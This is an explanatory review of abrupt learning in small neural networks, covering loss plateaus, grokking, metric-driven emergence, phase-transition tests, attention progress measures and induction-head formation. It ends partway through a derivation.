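# Sudden learning of algorithmic skills in neural networks, and whether internal signals come first

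## The tasks, the networks and the question

In abrupt learning, a neural network's performance on a task stays almost flat for a long time during training, then quickly climbs to near perfection. Researchers call the flat stretch a plateau. The pattern is easiest to produce in small networks that learn exact tasks, such as copying a sequence, sorting numbers or modular addition. Since 2022, several groups have studied such networks during the plateau to find out whether anything inside them changes before performance does.

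These tasks are of interest mainly because large language models also gain some abilities abruptly. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes the way general-purpose models acquire new capabilities as "often difficult to predict, even for developers". Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, treats this as a safety problem, since laboratories would like advance notice of a model's abilities. An internal measurement that reliably changed before behaviour did would give them that notice. Howe's evidence comes from small models and from abilities whose internal mechanism researchers already understand, so it still falls some way short of what a laboratory would need.

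### How a transformer works

Most of the experiments use a transformer, the type of network behind current language models. Its inputs and outputs are tokens, which are items from a fixed list called the vocabulary. In a language model a token is a word or part of a word, but in the small networks it is usually a single digit, letter or symbol.

The network first turns each token into a vector, a list of perhaps 128 numbers, and adds a second vector that marks the token's position. The vectors then pass through one or more layers, each with two parts, attention and a multilayer perceptron (MLP). Attention moves information between positions. For each position, the network computes weights over that position and the earlier ones, then collects information from them in proportion to those weights. The full grid of weights is the attention pattern, or attention map. A layer often has several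 attention heads side by side, each with its own pattern. The MLP transforms the vector at each position separately. The vector that a layer holds for a token is that token's hidden state. After the last layer, a linear map converts the hidden state into one score per vocabulary token, and the softmax function converts the scores into probabilities that add up to one. The network's answer is normally the most probable token.

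*What Happens During the Loss Plateau?* (Gopalani and Hu, 2025) uses a task in which attention and the rest of the network have different roles. The network receives sixteen numbers, and each output after the first is the remainder when the sum of two neighbouring inputs is divided by 17. For the fifth output, attention has to bring in the fourth and fifth inputs, and the rest of the network has to compute the result from that pair. A transformer with one layer and one attention head can do this perfectly.

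Training starts from random parameters, the adjustable numbers that people also call the network's weights. The loss measures how far the network's probabilities are from the right answers. For one token it is usually the negative natural logarithm of the probability on the correct choice. A network that spreads its probability evenly over 17 answers therefore has a loss of about 2.83, and one that puts 99% on the right answer has a loss of about 0.01. At each training step a program takes a batch of examples, computes the average loss, works out how the loss would respond to a small change in each weight, and moves all the weights slightly in the direction that lowers it. Many training recipes add weight decay, which also shrinks every weight by a small fraction at each step. Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022), in *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, write the combined update in a form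 equivalent to

θ ← (1 − λ)θ − η∇L

where θ stands for the weights, L for the loss on the batch, ∇L for its gradient, η for the learning rate (the size of the move) and λ for the strength of weight decay. With λ above zero, a solution that needs large weights carries a running cost even when its loss is already tiny.

Researchers save checkpoints, copies of the network at particular training steps, so that they can study training afterwards. In *The Geometric Anatomy of Capability Acquisition in Transformers*, Billa (2026) saved one every 100 steps for the first 10,000 steps, every 500 up to step 50,000 and every 2,000 after that. Billa's six networks range from 405,000 parameters in 2 layers to 151 million in 12. Model size means the number of parameters, and depth means the number of layers. Size and depth mostly increase together across Billa's networks, which makes their effects hard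 to separate.

### Four exact tasks

| Task | Input | Correct output |
|---|---|---|
| Copying | 4 9 1 | 4 9 1 |
| Sorting | 4 9 1 | 1 4 9 |
| Modular addition (modulo 113) | 100 and 50 | 37 |
| Parity | 1 0 1 1 | odd |

Copying and reversing require no calculation, because the network only has to fetch the right input for each output position. Sorting also requires comparing the inputs. Modular addition means adding two numbers, dividing the sum by a fixed number p and keeping the remainder, so 100 + 50 = 150 becomes 37 when p is 113. In the usual version of the task, each number is a separate symbol, and nothing in the input shows that 50 is next to 51. The network has to fill in the missing entries of an addition table made of these symbols. Billa's "modular arithmetic" is a different task, in which the network receives one number in ordinary digits and reduces it (45 modulo 13 is 6),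 so results on the two are not directly comparable.

Parity also comes in two versions. In Billa's, the network has to determine whether a whole string of four, six or eight bits contains an odd or even number of ones. Barak and colleagues use sparse parity, where only k of the n bits count and the network has to find out which. If bits 2, 5 and 9 are the relevant ones, the answer depends only on those three. With n = 50 and k = 3, the network has to search among 19,600 possible triples. A guess that includes two of the three relevant bits predicts the answer no better than a guess that includes none, because the missing bit flips the answer half the time.

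Exact tasks suit the study of sudden learning because the right answer is always known, and often the right algorithm is too. Gopalani and Hu can specify which input positions each output should draw on and measure, at every step, the share of attention that falls there. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, analysed a network that had learned modular addition and found an algorithm made of sines and cosines, so they knew what to look for at earlier checkpoints. Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, note that ordinary text has no such reference point, because no single attention pattern is the correct one for predicting the next word. Exact tasks also let the experimenter raise the difficulty by a known amount, with longer strings or larger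 numbers, and the runs take little enough compute to repeat from many random starts. However, these tasks are less realistic, and Billa lists the simplicity of the tasks, compared with natural language, among the study's limitations.

### Fixed training sets and fresh data

Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) named the most extreme form of delayed learning in *Grokking*. They trained a two-layer transformer with about 400,000 parameters on about 4,650 equations, half of all those of the form x / y = z modulo 97, and tested it on the other half. Accuracy on the training equations came close to 100% in fewer than 1,000 steps. Accuracy on the unseen equations barely moved until about step 100,000 and took close to a million steps to reach the same level. Grokking has since meant a rise in test accuracy long after a network has memorised a fixed training set. This delay contrasts with experience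 of large networks, where test curves closely follow training curves, as *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) points out.

The length of the delay depends heavily on the amount of data. On a task that combines permutations of five objects, with 25 to 30% of all equations in the training set, Power and colleagues found that removing 1% of the training data increased the median time to generalise by 40 to 50%. With larger training sets, the two accuracy curves were closer together. With weight decay, the network needed less than half as much data as it did with most other changes to the training setup.

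The million-step run, however, used no weight decay, and early reports seem to disagree about whether grokking requires it. Nanda and colleagues saw no grokking on modular addition without it, but their standard runs lasted 40,000 steps, so it is unclear whether a much longer run would have grokked. They also suggest that optimiser instabilities can substitute for weight decay in the runs where others saw grokking without it.

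Much of the work on copying, sorting and parity uses online training instead, with fresh examples at every step. With no fixed set to memorise, training and test loss are practically the same. The loss can still plateau and then drop suddenly. Barak and colleagues found this pattern in most of the networks they trained on sparse parity, and they also found grokking when they switched to a small fixed sample. Billa generates data during training too, but four-bit parity has only 16 possible inputs, so each one recurs many times, as it would with a fixed training set.

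Nanda and colleagues made the clearest comparison of the two settings by training a one-layer transformer to add five-digit numbers in both. When each step used new random pairs from the roughly ten billion possible, training and test loss fell together, in a series of drops that matched the separate digits of the answer. With only 700 training examples, training loss fell first and test loss fell much later. Two other tasks showed the same contrast when the researchers cut the data to 512 examples. A large enough training set also removes the delay. With 30% of all pairs, networks grokked addition modulo 113 but learned addition modulo 401 straight away, since 30% of the larger table is more than twelve times as many examples. Memorisation therefore explains the gap between training and test accuracy, but it isn't necessary for sudden learning.

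Gopalani and Hu make the same distinction between grokking and the plateaus they study, and it affects what an internal signal could add. In grokking, the training loss is already close to its minimum, and testing the network on unseen examples shows that it has not yet generalised, but not whether it is getting closer. In online training, the loss itself is stuck, so a stalled run and one about to succeed can look alike without internal measurements. A measurement that changes early in one setting may not do so in the other.

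### Sudden in time or sudden across sizes

The word "emergence" is also used for differences between models of different sizes. Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, call an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. Each point on their graphs is a separate model. In the GPT-3 family, for example, performance on a test of simple arithmetic, including three-digit addition and subtraction, stayed close to zero until the models reached 13 billion parameters. These graphs don't show when the 13-billion-parameter model learned to add during training. The question of whether internal signals come before behaviour concerns sudden learning within a single training run.

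Jumps in ability across model sizes and jumps during training are connected. Baherwani and colleagues examined Pythia, a family of public language models with saved checkpoints, at five sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with ten random starts at each size. The ability to continue a repeated sequence appeared abruptly, at a training step that varied widely between random starts. Larger models learned it earlier on average. All ten runs succeeded at both 160 million and 410 million parameters, while some of the smaller models had not learned the task when training ended. If some of those would have learned it with more steps, then the apparent jump across sizes is partly due to training ending before they made the jump.

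### What would count as a lead

Billa makes the central question measurable by asking whether the geometry of a network's hidden states changes before its behaviour does. The question also applies to other internal quantities, such as the share of attention on the right positions or the curvature of the loss around the current weights. Answering it requires knowing when in training the internal quantity changes and when the behaviour changes.

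A skill appears in a network's behaviour at the acquisition step, the first training step at which the network meets a stated accuracy criterion and keeps meeting it. Billa requires at least 50% accuracy at three consecutive checkpoints. This threshold suits multiplication, where guesses are almost always wrong, but not parity, where guesses are right half the time. The low threshold may partly explain why Billa's acquisition steps for parity vary so much, from 900 in the smallest network to 3,700 in one eighteen times its size and back to 600 in a still larger one.

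Dating the internal change also requires a rule, such as taking the step at which a quantity reaches its minimum or crosses a threshold. If that step comes before the acquisition step, the quantity is a precursor, and the number of steps between them is its lead time. For example, a change at step 3,000 and acquisition at step 5,000 give a lead time of 2,000 steps. With checkpoints 500 steps apart, that figure could be off by nearly 500 in either direction, and a lead of 200 steps might not show up at all. Some quantities rise gradually through the whole plateau. These are called progress measures, and their lead time depends on the threshold chosen.

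An early signal may not help an observer in the middle of training, who does not know how the run will end. Howe therefore allows the observer one alarm per run, based only on the measurements so far. The lead is the step of the event minus the step of the alarm, and an alarm after the event earns no credit. Howe also includes runs in which the ability never appears, and the false-alarm rate is the share of these runs that set off the alarm. A quantity that changes early in every run, whether or not the network learns the task, can have a long lead but no value as a warning. Runs that stop too soon are harder to score, because the network might have learned the task after the alarm if training had continued.

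## How sudden the jump is depends on how it is measured

When an answer has several tokens, researchers usually count it as correct only if every token is right. This rule, called exact match, can make steady improvement look like a jump. If a network gets each token of a five-token answer right with probability q, independently of the others, it gets the whole answer right with probability q⁵.

| Probability that each token is right (q) | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.99 |
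|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact-match accuracy (q⁵) | 3% | 8% | 17% | 33% | 59% | 95% |
| Average number of wrong tokens | 2.5 | 2.0 | 1.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.05 |

As q, the probability of getting each token right, rises from 0.5 to 0.9 in steps of 0.1, accuracy on five-token answers goes from 3% to 59%. Almost half of that gain comes in the last step, although the average number of wrong tokens falls by the same amount at each step. With q at 0.8, accuracy is 51% on three-token answers but only 17% on eight-token answers, so a network with the same skill per token can meet a 50% criterion on one and be far from it on the other. Real errors are not independent, and if they fall mostly on the same difficult examples, accuracy on five-token answers will be higher than q⁵. Tasks with a one-token answer, such as the usual version of modular addition, do not have this problem because their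 accuracy is just q.

### The metric argument and the replies to it

*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) uses this arithmetic to challenge reports of emergence across models of different sizes. It supposes that a model's loss per token falls smoothly as its number of parameters N grows, for instance as (N/c)^α with α below zero. The probability of a correct token is e^(−loss), which also changes smoothly. Raising that probability to the power of the answer's length gives a curve that stays near zero and then climbs steeply, even though no model differs in kind from the next smaller one.

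Schaeffer and colleagues scored the same outputs from the GPT-3 family in two ways. On two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition, exact match produced sharp jumps for the longer answers, while token edit distance, the number of token insertions, deletions or replacements needed to correct an answer, improved smoothly. Small test sets had made the jumps look even sharper, because a model that is right once in a thousand attempts will usually score zero on a hundred questions. With more questions, even the smallest models scored above chance. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of language-model tests, more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under either exact match or an equally all-or-nothing score for multiple-choice questions. The team also deliberately produced "emergent" abilities in image networks, for example by counting an image as reconstructed only if the error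 was below a cutoff.

Wei, in *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*, replies that exact match is often what people care about. Someone who asks for 15 + 23 wants 38, and any partial credit for 37 would be arbitrary. This is a good reason to define acquisition by accuracy, since doing the task means reaching a threshold, but it doesn't show that the network changes suddenly on the way to that threshold.

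Jumps under continuous metrics are stronger evidence against the explanation that sudden jumps come from the choice of metric. Quanta Magazine's *How Quickly Do Large Language Models Learn Unexpected Skills?* quotes Alex Tamkin, a researcher at Anthropic, as saying that the literature contains such cases. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) reports one in language models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters. On two multiple-choice exams, accuracy stayed at the level of guessing until the loss on general text fell to about 2.2, and the probability given to the correct option began to rise at about the same point. The Brier score, which sums the squared errors of the probabilities, improved earlier, but Du and colleagues caution that it can improve without any gain in ability. With four options, a model with no information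 about the answer can improve its average Brier score from 1.5 to 0.75 by giving each option 25% instead of guessing at random with full confidence.

*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (Zhao, Qin and colleagues, 2025) complicates both positions. The researchers trained small transformers on addition with up to 35 digits, using 200 random starts at each model size, and tested them on 40 digits. At many sizes, the runs split into a successful group and a failing group. The split remained when the researchers replaced exact match with a continuous measure, the loss on the worst token of each answer. The share of successful runs mostly rose gradually with size. A graph with one run per size can therefore show a sudden jump or a smooth rise, depending on the random starts.

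### Smooth and sudden curves within one run

The same arithmetic applies if training steps replace model size, and Levi, Beck and Bar Sinai (2023), in *Grokking in Linear Estimators*, found a case where the metric accounts for grokking entirely. Their "student" is a linear map that learns to imitate another linear map, the "teacher". An output counts as correct if its squared error is below a cutoff ε. For a loss ℒ, accuracy is then

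A = erf(√(ε / 2ℒ))

where erf, the error function, is an S-shaped curve that here runs from 0 to 1. As the loss falls tenfold at a time, from 100ε to 10ε, ε and 0.1ε, accuracy goes from 8% to 25%, 68% and almost 100%. Nothing in the student changes in kind as the loss passes ε.

Test accuracy rises later than training accuracy because the test loss is larger late in training. Both losses shrink steadily, but the test loss crosses the cutoff much later. It exceeds the training loss by a factor of about 1/(1 − √λ)², where λ is the number of input dimensions divided by the number of training examples. With λ = 0.9, that factor is about 380. Levi and colleagues point out that accuracy depends only on the loss in this model, which is not generally true. Their result proves that a late jump in test accuracy can happen without a new algorithm, though the transformers trained on modular addition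 may still learn one.

In online training, the loss itself plateaus. Loss is a continuous measure, so a threshold in the scoring can't explain those plateaus. In large language models, results suggest that the suddenness depends more on how it is measured. *Training Trajectories of Language Models Across Scales* (2022) reports that some tasks show a sudden improvement when the final versions of different-sized models are compared, but smooth growth over the course of each model's training.

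However, the average loss can fall smoothly even when a network learns many small skills abruptly, if it learns them at different times. Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, looked for such skills in a network learning to add three-digit numbers. They grouped examples whose losses changed at the same time, and the groups matched the positions of the digits in the answer. When they also split each change in loss by the direction the weights moved, they found a group of examples that depended on carrying a digit. The overall loss curve did not show these separate changes.

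### Two yardsticks on the same networks

Billa recorded accuracy and log-probability at every checkpoint. Log-probability here is the negative of the average loss per answer token, so it rises towards zero as the network learns. On every task, log-probability passed the midpoint between its initial and final values 3 to 15 times earlier than accuracy passed 50%. Accuracy was typically still between 0 and 15% at that midpoint.

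A rough calculation helps explain the difference. Billa's networks choose among 41 characters. A network that spreads its probability evenly gives the correct character a log-probability of about −3.7, and a perfect network gives it 0. The midpoint, about −1.86, corresponds to a probability of only 16% on the correct character. A network that has learned only that the answers to sums are made of digits, and guesses evenly among the ten digits, scores about −2.3, which is 38% of the way from even guessing among all 41 characters to a perfect score.

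Changing how acquisition is measured can reverse the order in which the internal signal and the skill appear. Billa's main candidate for a precursor is the effective rank of the hidden states, which falls to a minimum early in training and then recovers. The table shows the share of cases in which this minimum came before acquisition on the three hard tasks (addition, multiplication and modular arithmetic). In the middle four columns, acquisition is defined by how far log-probability has risen from its initial value toward its final value.

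| Network size | 25% of the way | 50% of the way | 75% of the way | 90% of the way | Accuracy of at least 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 405,000 | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 1.8 million | 0% | 89% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 7.4 million | 0% | 33% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 25.2 million | 0% | 33% | 89% | 100% | 89% |
| 85 million | 0% | 22% | 78% | 100% | 89% |
| *Typical accuracy at that point* | *0–10%* | *0–15%* | *30–65%* | *50–90%* | *50% or more* |

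In the 85-million-parameter network, the internal change came before acquisition in 22% of cases when acquisition was defined as the midpoint of the rise in log-probability, and in all cases when it was defined as 90% of the rise. In the smallest network, the internal change came first in all cases even with the midpoint definition. With a 25% threshold, the change in behaviour came first at every network size, but the calculation above suggests that a network could pass that threshold without learning any arithmetic.

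Billa's main result, a rate of 100% on hard tasks at every network size, covers only the middle of three difficulty levels. With all levels included, the last column shows a rate of 89%, or eight of nine cases, for the two largest networks in the table. The exception is probably one-digit multiplication, which these networks learned at steps 900 and 500, while effective rank was falling sharply somewhere between steps 200 and 1,000. Billa found that moving the accuracy threshold anywhere between 30% and 70% did not change the hard-task rate, so the conclusion depends much more on the kind of metric than on the exact accuracy required.

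Billa prefers accuracy because a network at the midpoint of log-probability cannot yet do the task. That is reasonable for testing whether the hidden states change before the network becomes competent. But log-probability could also serve as a warning. It requires only the network's outputs and a set of correct answers, and in the larger networks its midpoint usually came before the minimum in effective rank. To justify the extra work, an internal measurement would have to add information that log-probability doesn't provide.

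### Dating and sizing the jump

A threshold uses only the few checkpoints around the crossing. Miller, Gleeson and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Sharpness in Grokking*, instead fit an S-shaped curve to the whole record of accuracy A at time t:

A(t) = a · erf(s(t − t\*)) + b

Here erf runs from −1 to 1. The constants a and b set the lowest and highest accuracy, t\* is the training step at the midpoint, and s is the sharpness. For a task where accuracy starts near zero, a and b are both ½, the midpoint is 50%, and the rise from 10% to 90% takes about 1.8/s steps. For parity, a is ¼ and b is ¾, which puts the midpoint at 75%, well above chance. A poor fit suggests that the curve is not a single S-shaped jump.

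Miller and colleagues fit separate curves to training and test accuracy. The relative grokking gap is the time of the test rise divided by the time of the training rise, minus one. The relative sharpness is the test curve's sharpness parameter, s, divided by the training curve's. They measured both in the linear model of Levi and colleagues and in a two-layer network learning parity, where they lengthened the delay by adding irrelevant random bits to the input. In both settings, runs with a larger gap had a gentler rise in test accuracy, measured by either relative sharpness or maximum slope, so a long delay doesn't imply a sharp jump. In the million-step run of Power and colleagues, the rise in test accuracy took several times as long as the flat stretch before it. It looks sudden only on a logarithmic time axis, where the steps from 100,000 to a million take up the same width as those from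 100 to 1,000.

Kangaslahti and colleagues date the start of a jump, rather than its middle, by finding where the curve accelerates most. For a rising quantity f and a spacing Δ, this is the step t with the largest value of

[f(t + Δ) − f(t)] − [f(t) − f(t − Δ)]

Suppose accuracy is 2%, 3%, 40%, 90% and 95% at steps 1,000, 2,000, 3,000, 4,000 and 5,000, and stays high afterwards. The acceleration rule places the jump at step 2,000, a fitted midpoint places it at about step 3,200, and a sustained 50% criterion places it at step 4,000. An internal change at step 3,000 would therefore come 1,000 steps after the jump under the acceleration rule, about 200 steps before it under the fitted midpoint, and 1,000 steps before it under the 50% criterion.

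Schaeffer and colleagues used an emergence score from earlier work on BIG-Bench to measure how sharply results change across a series of models of different sizes. The score is the difference between the best and worst results divided by the typical difference between neighbouring models, with a plus or minus sign for the direction of the change. If eleven models improve evenly from 0 to 100%, the score is 10. If they improve by one point at a time except for one leap of 91 points, it is 100. The score also depends on the number of models, since twenty-one models improving evenly over the same range would score 20. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) considers the criteria for calling a result emergent open to debate, and disputes that changing the metric removes the jump on every task.

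### Whether the jump is a phase transition

Researchers often call these jumps phase transitions, by analogy with water freezing, but physicists use the term more strictly. A perfectly abrupt change is possible only in an infinitely large system. In a finite system, even a true transition is somewhat gradual, but it becomes sharper as the system grows, whereas a smooth crossover stays gradual at any size. Researchers therefore can't distinguish the two from one steep curve and need to compare systems of several sizes.

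In *Grokking as a Falsifiable Finite-Size Transition* (2026), Bi, Zhang and colleagues applied this test to modular addition. They treated the modulus p as the size of the system and kept the transformer the same. For each of 13 primes from 53 to 251, they trained networks on ten fractions of the addition table, with 50 random starts each. Their measure of order, m, compares the variance of the hidden states along their five strongest directions with the variance along all the others, on a logarithmic scale, so it is high when a few directions dominate. As p grew, m rose from low to high over a narrower range of training fractions.

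A sharper rise is necessary for a transition but not sufficient, so Bi and colleagues also computed a version of the Binder cumulant, a standard tool in physics:

U = 1 − ⟨m⁴⟩ / (3⟨m²⟩²)

The angle brackets stand for an average over random starts. At a true transition, the curves of U for different sizes should cross at about the same training fraction. They crossed near 0.39, and near 0.42 in a follow-up with more closely spaced fractions and primes up to 397. The peak in the variation of m between random starts should also keep growing with p at a transition, but level off in a crossover. A formula for continued growth fit better than one for levelling off, by 11.4 points on the Akaike information criterion (a measure for comparing how well models fit) and by 16.8 in the follow-up. This is strong evidence against that levelling-off formula, but other forms of crossover remain possible.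 The results also leave open whether the transition is continuous or, like freezing, has two distinct states that can coexist.

Bi and colleagues averaged m over the last 40 measurements of each run, so this sharpening shows how abruptly the end state depends on the amount of training data, not how abruptly a network changes during training. *Scaling and Renormalization in Neural Networks* (2026) applies a similar analysis to training time. The theory predicts that the transition narrows as a power of p, and across 350 runs the exponent that best aligned the accuracy curves was close to the predicted one. But those curves are averages over runs, so their transitions would also narrow if the runs jumped at more similar times, even if no individual jump became steeper.

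## Copying and sorting: how attention learns where to look

To copy or sort a list, a transformer must first use attention to find the right inputs. Gopalani and Hu compared the progress of attention with the loss on their moving-window sum task, in which the model adds neighbouring inputs modulo 17.

### What the network does during the plateau

The inputs are random numbers between 1 and 16, and the first of the sixteen outputs is a copy of the first input. Each later output is

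yᵢ = (xᵢ₋₁ + xᵢ) mod 17

so an input that starts 5, 14, 9 has an output that starts 5, 2, 6. The one-layer network trains on 256 new sequences at every step, without weight decay. Gopalani and Hu removed the softmax from its attention, because earlier research had linked softmax to abrupt learning. Without it, the loss still plateaus and then drops. With it, the plateau is longer.

Early in training, the network learns to copy the first input but makes almost no progress on the other fifteen outputs. A network that copied the first input and guessed the rest would get about 12% of the outputs right. Gopalani and Hu call this a partial solution, and they found similar ones on other tasks. A network learning to add four-digit numbers first learns the final carry, which is always 0 or 1. A network learning to rearrange a list in a specified order first outputs the correct numbers in the wrong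 order.

The outputs also become repetitive. The share of outputs that equal the next output rises to about 0.8 in roughly the first 50 steps, whereas in correct answers it would be about 0.06. At the same time, the hidden states at different output positions become nearly parallel. Gopalani and Hu measured this with cosine similarity,

cos(hᵢ, hⱼ) = hᵢ · hⱼ / (‖hᵢ‖ ‖hⱼ‖)

which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. Averaged over all pairs of output positions except the first, it climbs to about 0.95. The last part of the network then receives almost the same vector everywhere, so it is not surprising that it keeps producing the same number. The vectors still differ when they enter the attention layer and are almost parallel when they leave it. Gopalani and Hu found the same collapse early in the training of Pythia and another family of language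 models, OLMo.

Repetition seems to be easy for a transformer to learn. When the correct answer was the first input written sixteen times, the loss had no noticeable plateau. But the training data alone doesn't explain why networks repeat themselves. On a running-total task, Gopalani and Hu chose inputs so that no correct answer contained the same number twice in a row, yet the network's outputs early in training still consisted of only a few different numbers.

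### Attention improves before the loss does

To follow the search for the right inputs, Gopalani and Hu defined an attention progress measure:

APM = Σ over (i, j) in Ω of |Aᵢⱼ| / Σ over all (i, j) of |Aᵢⱼ|

Aᵢⱼ is the attention from output i to token j, and Ω is the set of correct pairs. The absolute values are necessary because attention without softmax can be negative. Perfect attention would score 1, and attention spread evenly over all earlier tokens would score between 0.06 and 0.11.

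The attention measure rose from near 0 to nearly 0.8 over training, much more gradually than accuracy. Between steps 50 and 150, it improved noticeably while the loss barely moved, so on this task it is a precursor, with a lead of up to about 100 steps, depending on the threshold. Repetition and cosine similarity also fell during those 100 steps. Repetition is visible in the outputs, so an observer with no access to the network's internals would also have seen a sign of progress.

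A simple calculation suggests why better attention barely lowers the loss at first. If the network finds only one of the two inputs it needs, it can rule out just one of the seventeen possible answers, so its best possible loss on that output falls only from about 2.83 to 2.77. In plain copying, the single relevant input gives the whole answer. This fits the finding that copying and reversing a list have only a very brief plateau, and that copying shows the weakest signs of repetition and collapse. The moving-window sum, which has a long plateau, requires the network to both find the relevant inputs and combine them.

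### Changing attention changes the plateau

An early rise in attention could be a side effect of some other change that ends the plateau. To test this, Gopalani and Hu multiplied the attention at the correct positions by a constant during training. With a constant of 10 from the first step, the plateau was shorter and cosine similarity peaked briefly at about 0.6. When they started at step 25, 50 or 75 instead, similarity dropped immediately and the network again learned sooner. Constants of 0.2 and 0.5, which weaken this attention, prolonged the plateau, the repetition and the collapse.

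They also took components from a fully trained network, froze them, and trained the rest again from random weights.

| Frozen components from the trained network | Result |
|---|---|
| Embeddings and the attention weights that decide where to look | No significant plateau; similarity reaches about 0.45 |
| Embeddings and all attention weights | No significant plateau, slightly faster learning; similarity reaches about 0.15 |
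| MLP | Plateau, repetition and collapse remain |
| Embeddings without attention | Plateau, repetition and collapse remain |

The embeddings are the vectors that the network assigns to tokens and positions. The runs with learned attention had to include them, because attention weights work only with the embeddings they were trained with. But the embeddings made little difference on their own, so the attention pattern removes the plateau.

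This is much stronger evidence than timing alone. In this network, slow learning of attention delays the rest, and the attention progress measure tracks the cause of that delay. Gopalani and Hu leave open why attention is slow to learn.

### Copying when the position keeps changing

In the copying task above, the fifth output always comes from the fifth input, so the network can learn a fixed set of positions. Copying from context is harder because the right position depends on what the text contains. If a passage includes A followed by B, and A appears again later, B is a good guess for the next token, wherever the first A was.

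Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, studied how transformers do this with two attention heads in different layers. A previous-token head, in the earlier layer, adds a record of the preceding token to each token's hidden state, so B's records that it followed A. When A appears again, an induction head in a later layer attends to the token with a record of A, which is B, and raises the probability that B comes next. A standard one-layer transformer can't do this, because its only layer computes attention before any token carries a record of the one before it.

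Olsson and colleagues tracked 34 transformers through training. In models with at least two layers, induction heads formed between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens. Over the same period, the models became much better at using context. Loss was lower on the 500th token of a passage than on the 50th, and this gap grew from less than 0.15 to about 0.4. The change produced a visible bump in the overall loss curve. On the opening of *Harry Potter*, a model became better at completing "Dursleys", which had already appeared, but worse at predicting the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed the earlier uses of "Mrs".

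In these results, the heads and the ability appear together. The researchers had only about 15 checkpoints for the large models, so they could easily have missed one appearing shortly before the other.

They did find good evidence that the heads matter. In one experiment, they changed the architecture so that attention could compare the current token with a mixture of each earlier token and the one before it. This does the previous-token head's job. One-layer models then acquired the ability, and deeper models acquired it earlier. When they removed induction heads from small, trained attention-only models, almost all of the benefit from context disappeared. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out that removing a head from a finished model shows only that the behaviour depends on it at that checkpoint. The architecture change is better evidence about development because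 it altered when the mechanism could form.

In *When Do Attention Circuits Form?*, Xu (2026) looked for an earlier signal in three language models, Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE 1B-7B. One candidate was the effective rank of a head's outputs, which is roughly the number of directions they use across 2,000 test sequences. Xu compared it with the ratio of the head's attention on the correct token to its attention on other tokens, and counted a head as an induction head once this ratio passed 50. The table shows the strongest induction head in Pythia.

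| Training tokens | Effective rank of the head's outputs | Attention ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 0.13 billion | 2.6 | 1.0 |
| 0.54 billion | 27.4 | 0.2 |
| 1.07 billion | 13.2 | 3.9 |
| 6.29 billion | 48.1 | 171.8 |
| 20.97 billion | 35.6 | 150.7 |

Effective rank jumped while the attention ratio was still near zero. Because there were so few checkpoints, the lead could be anywhere from half a billion to six billion tokens. In all ten induction heads that Xu examined, effective rank rose one or two checkpoints before the attention ratio. However, it also rises in heads that develop other functions, so a rise isn't enough to predict that an induction head will form. Both measurements are also internal, so comparing them doesn't show when the model's predictions improved.

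Another drawback of following individual heads is that the heads performing induction change during training. In OLMoE, the two strongest induction heads at the first checkpoint had ratios of 165 and 156, which fell to 3 and 1 by the end of training. In each of the three models, only about a third of the heads in either the early or the final set were in both.

### Which part has to form first

An induction head needs several parts, and researchers have used small networks to study them separately. Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024), in *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, trained a two-layer, attention-only transformer. Each sequence contained two labeled images from different classes, then a third image from one of those classes, which the network had to label. Labels changed at random between sequences, so the answer was always in the context.

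With five possible labels, random guessing would be right 20% of the time. The network soon reached 50% and stayed there, because it had learned to choose one of the two labels in the context but not which of them was correct. This is another partial solution, like outputting the right numbers in the wrong order. Accuracy then rose abruptly to 99.99%. The difference between attention to the correct label and attention to the wrong one rose along with accuracy, so on this task attention was not a clear early sign of the jump.

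Singh and colleagues used a method called clamping to find out what delayed the network's learning. Throughout training, they replaced the output of one part of the mechanism with its ideal values and let the network learn the rest. They divided the mechanism into the previous-token step, matching (finding the earlier image that corresponds to the new one) and copying (turning that image's label into the answer).

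| Parts supplied from the start | Parts left to learn | Shape of the loss curve |
|---|---|---|
| None | All | Long plateau, then a drop over about 200,000 steps |
| Only the attention pattern of the previous-token step | Everything else | Similar to the unaided run |
| Whole previous-token step | Matching and copying | Sharper drop, over about 75,000 steps |
| Copying | Previous-token step and matching | Short plateau, then a drop over about 50,000 steps |
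| Previous-token step and copying | Matching | Close to a smooth decline |
| Previous-token step and matching | Copying | Smooth decline |

The network learned more or less smoothly when only one part was missing, and the abrupt drop appeared when several parts had to develop together. Singh and colleagues explain this with a simple model in which the output is the product of three quantities, a, b and c, which all start small. The gradient for a is proportional to b × c. If b and c are both 0.1, a learns at about 1% of the speed it would if both were 1.

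The division between matching and copying also explains some delays in the jump. More classes of image slowed matching but not copying, while more possible labels slowed copying but not matching, and either change postponed the jump. A run could therefore score well on matching while the jump is still delayed because the network hasn't learned to copy.

These experiments show which parts the network needs, but not the order in which they form. Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, derived an order for a simplified transformer. It receives a list of N labelled items, followed by one of those items again, and must output that item's label. When the weights start at zero, training can change only 19 independent quantities, and in experiments only three of them ended up mattering. These are the strengths of previous-token attention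 (α), matching (β) and the output step that passes on whatever label the network retrieves (γ). Under further simplifying assumptions, including that only these three can change, the researchers proved that γ always passes ½ first, then β, then α. The time γ takes to reach ½ grows in proportion to N, and the times for β and α grow in proportion to N².

The reasoning runs as follows:

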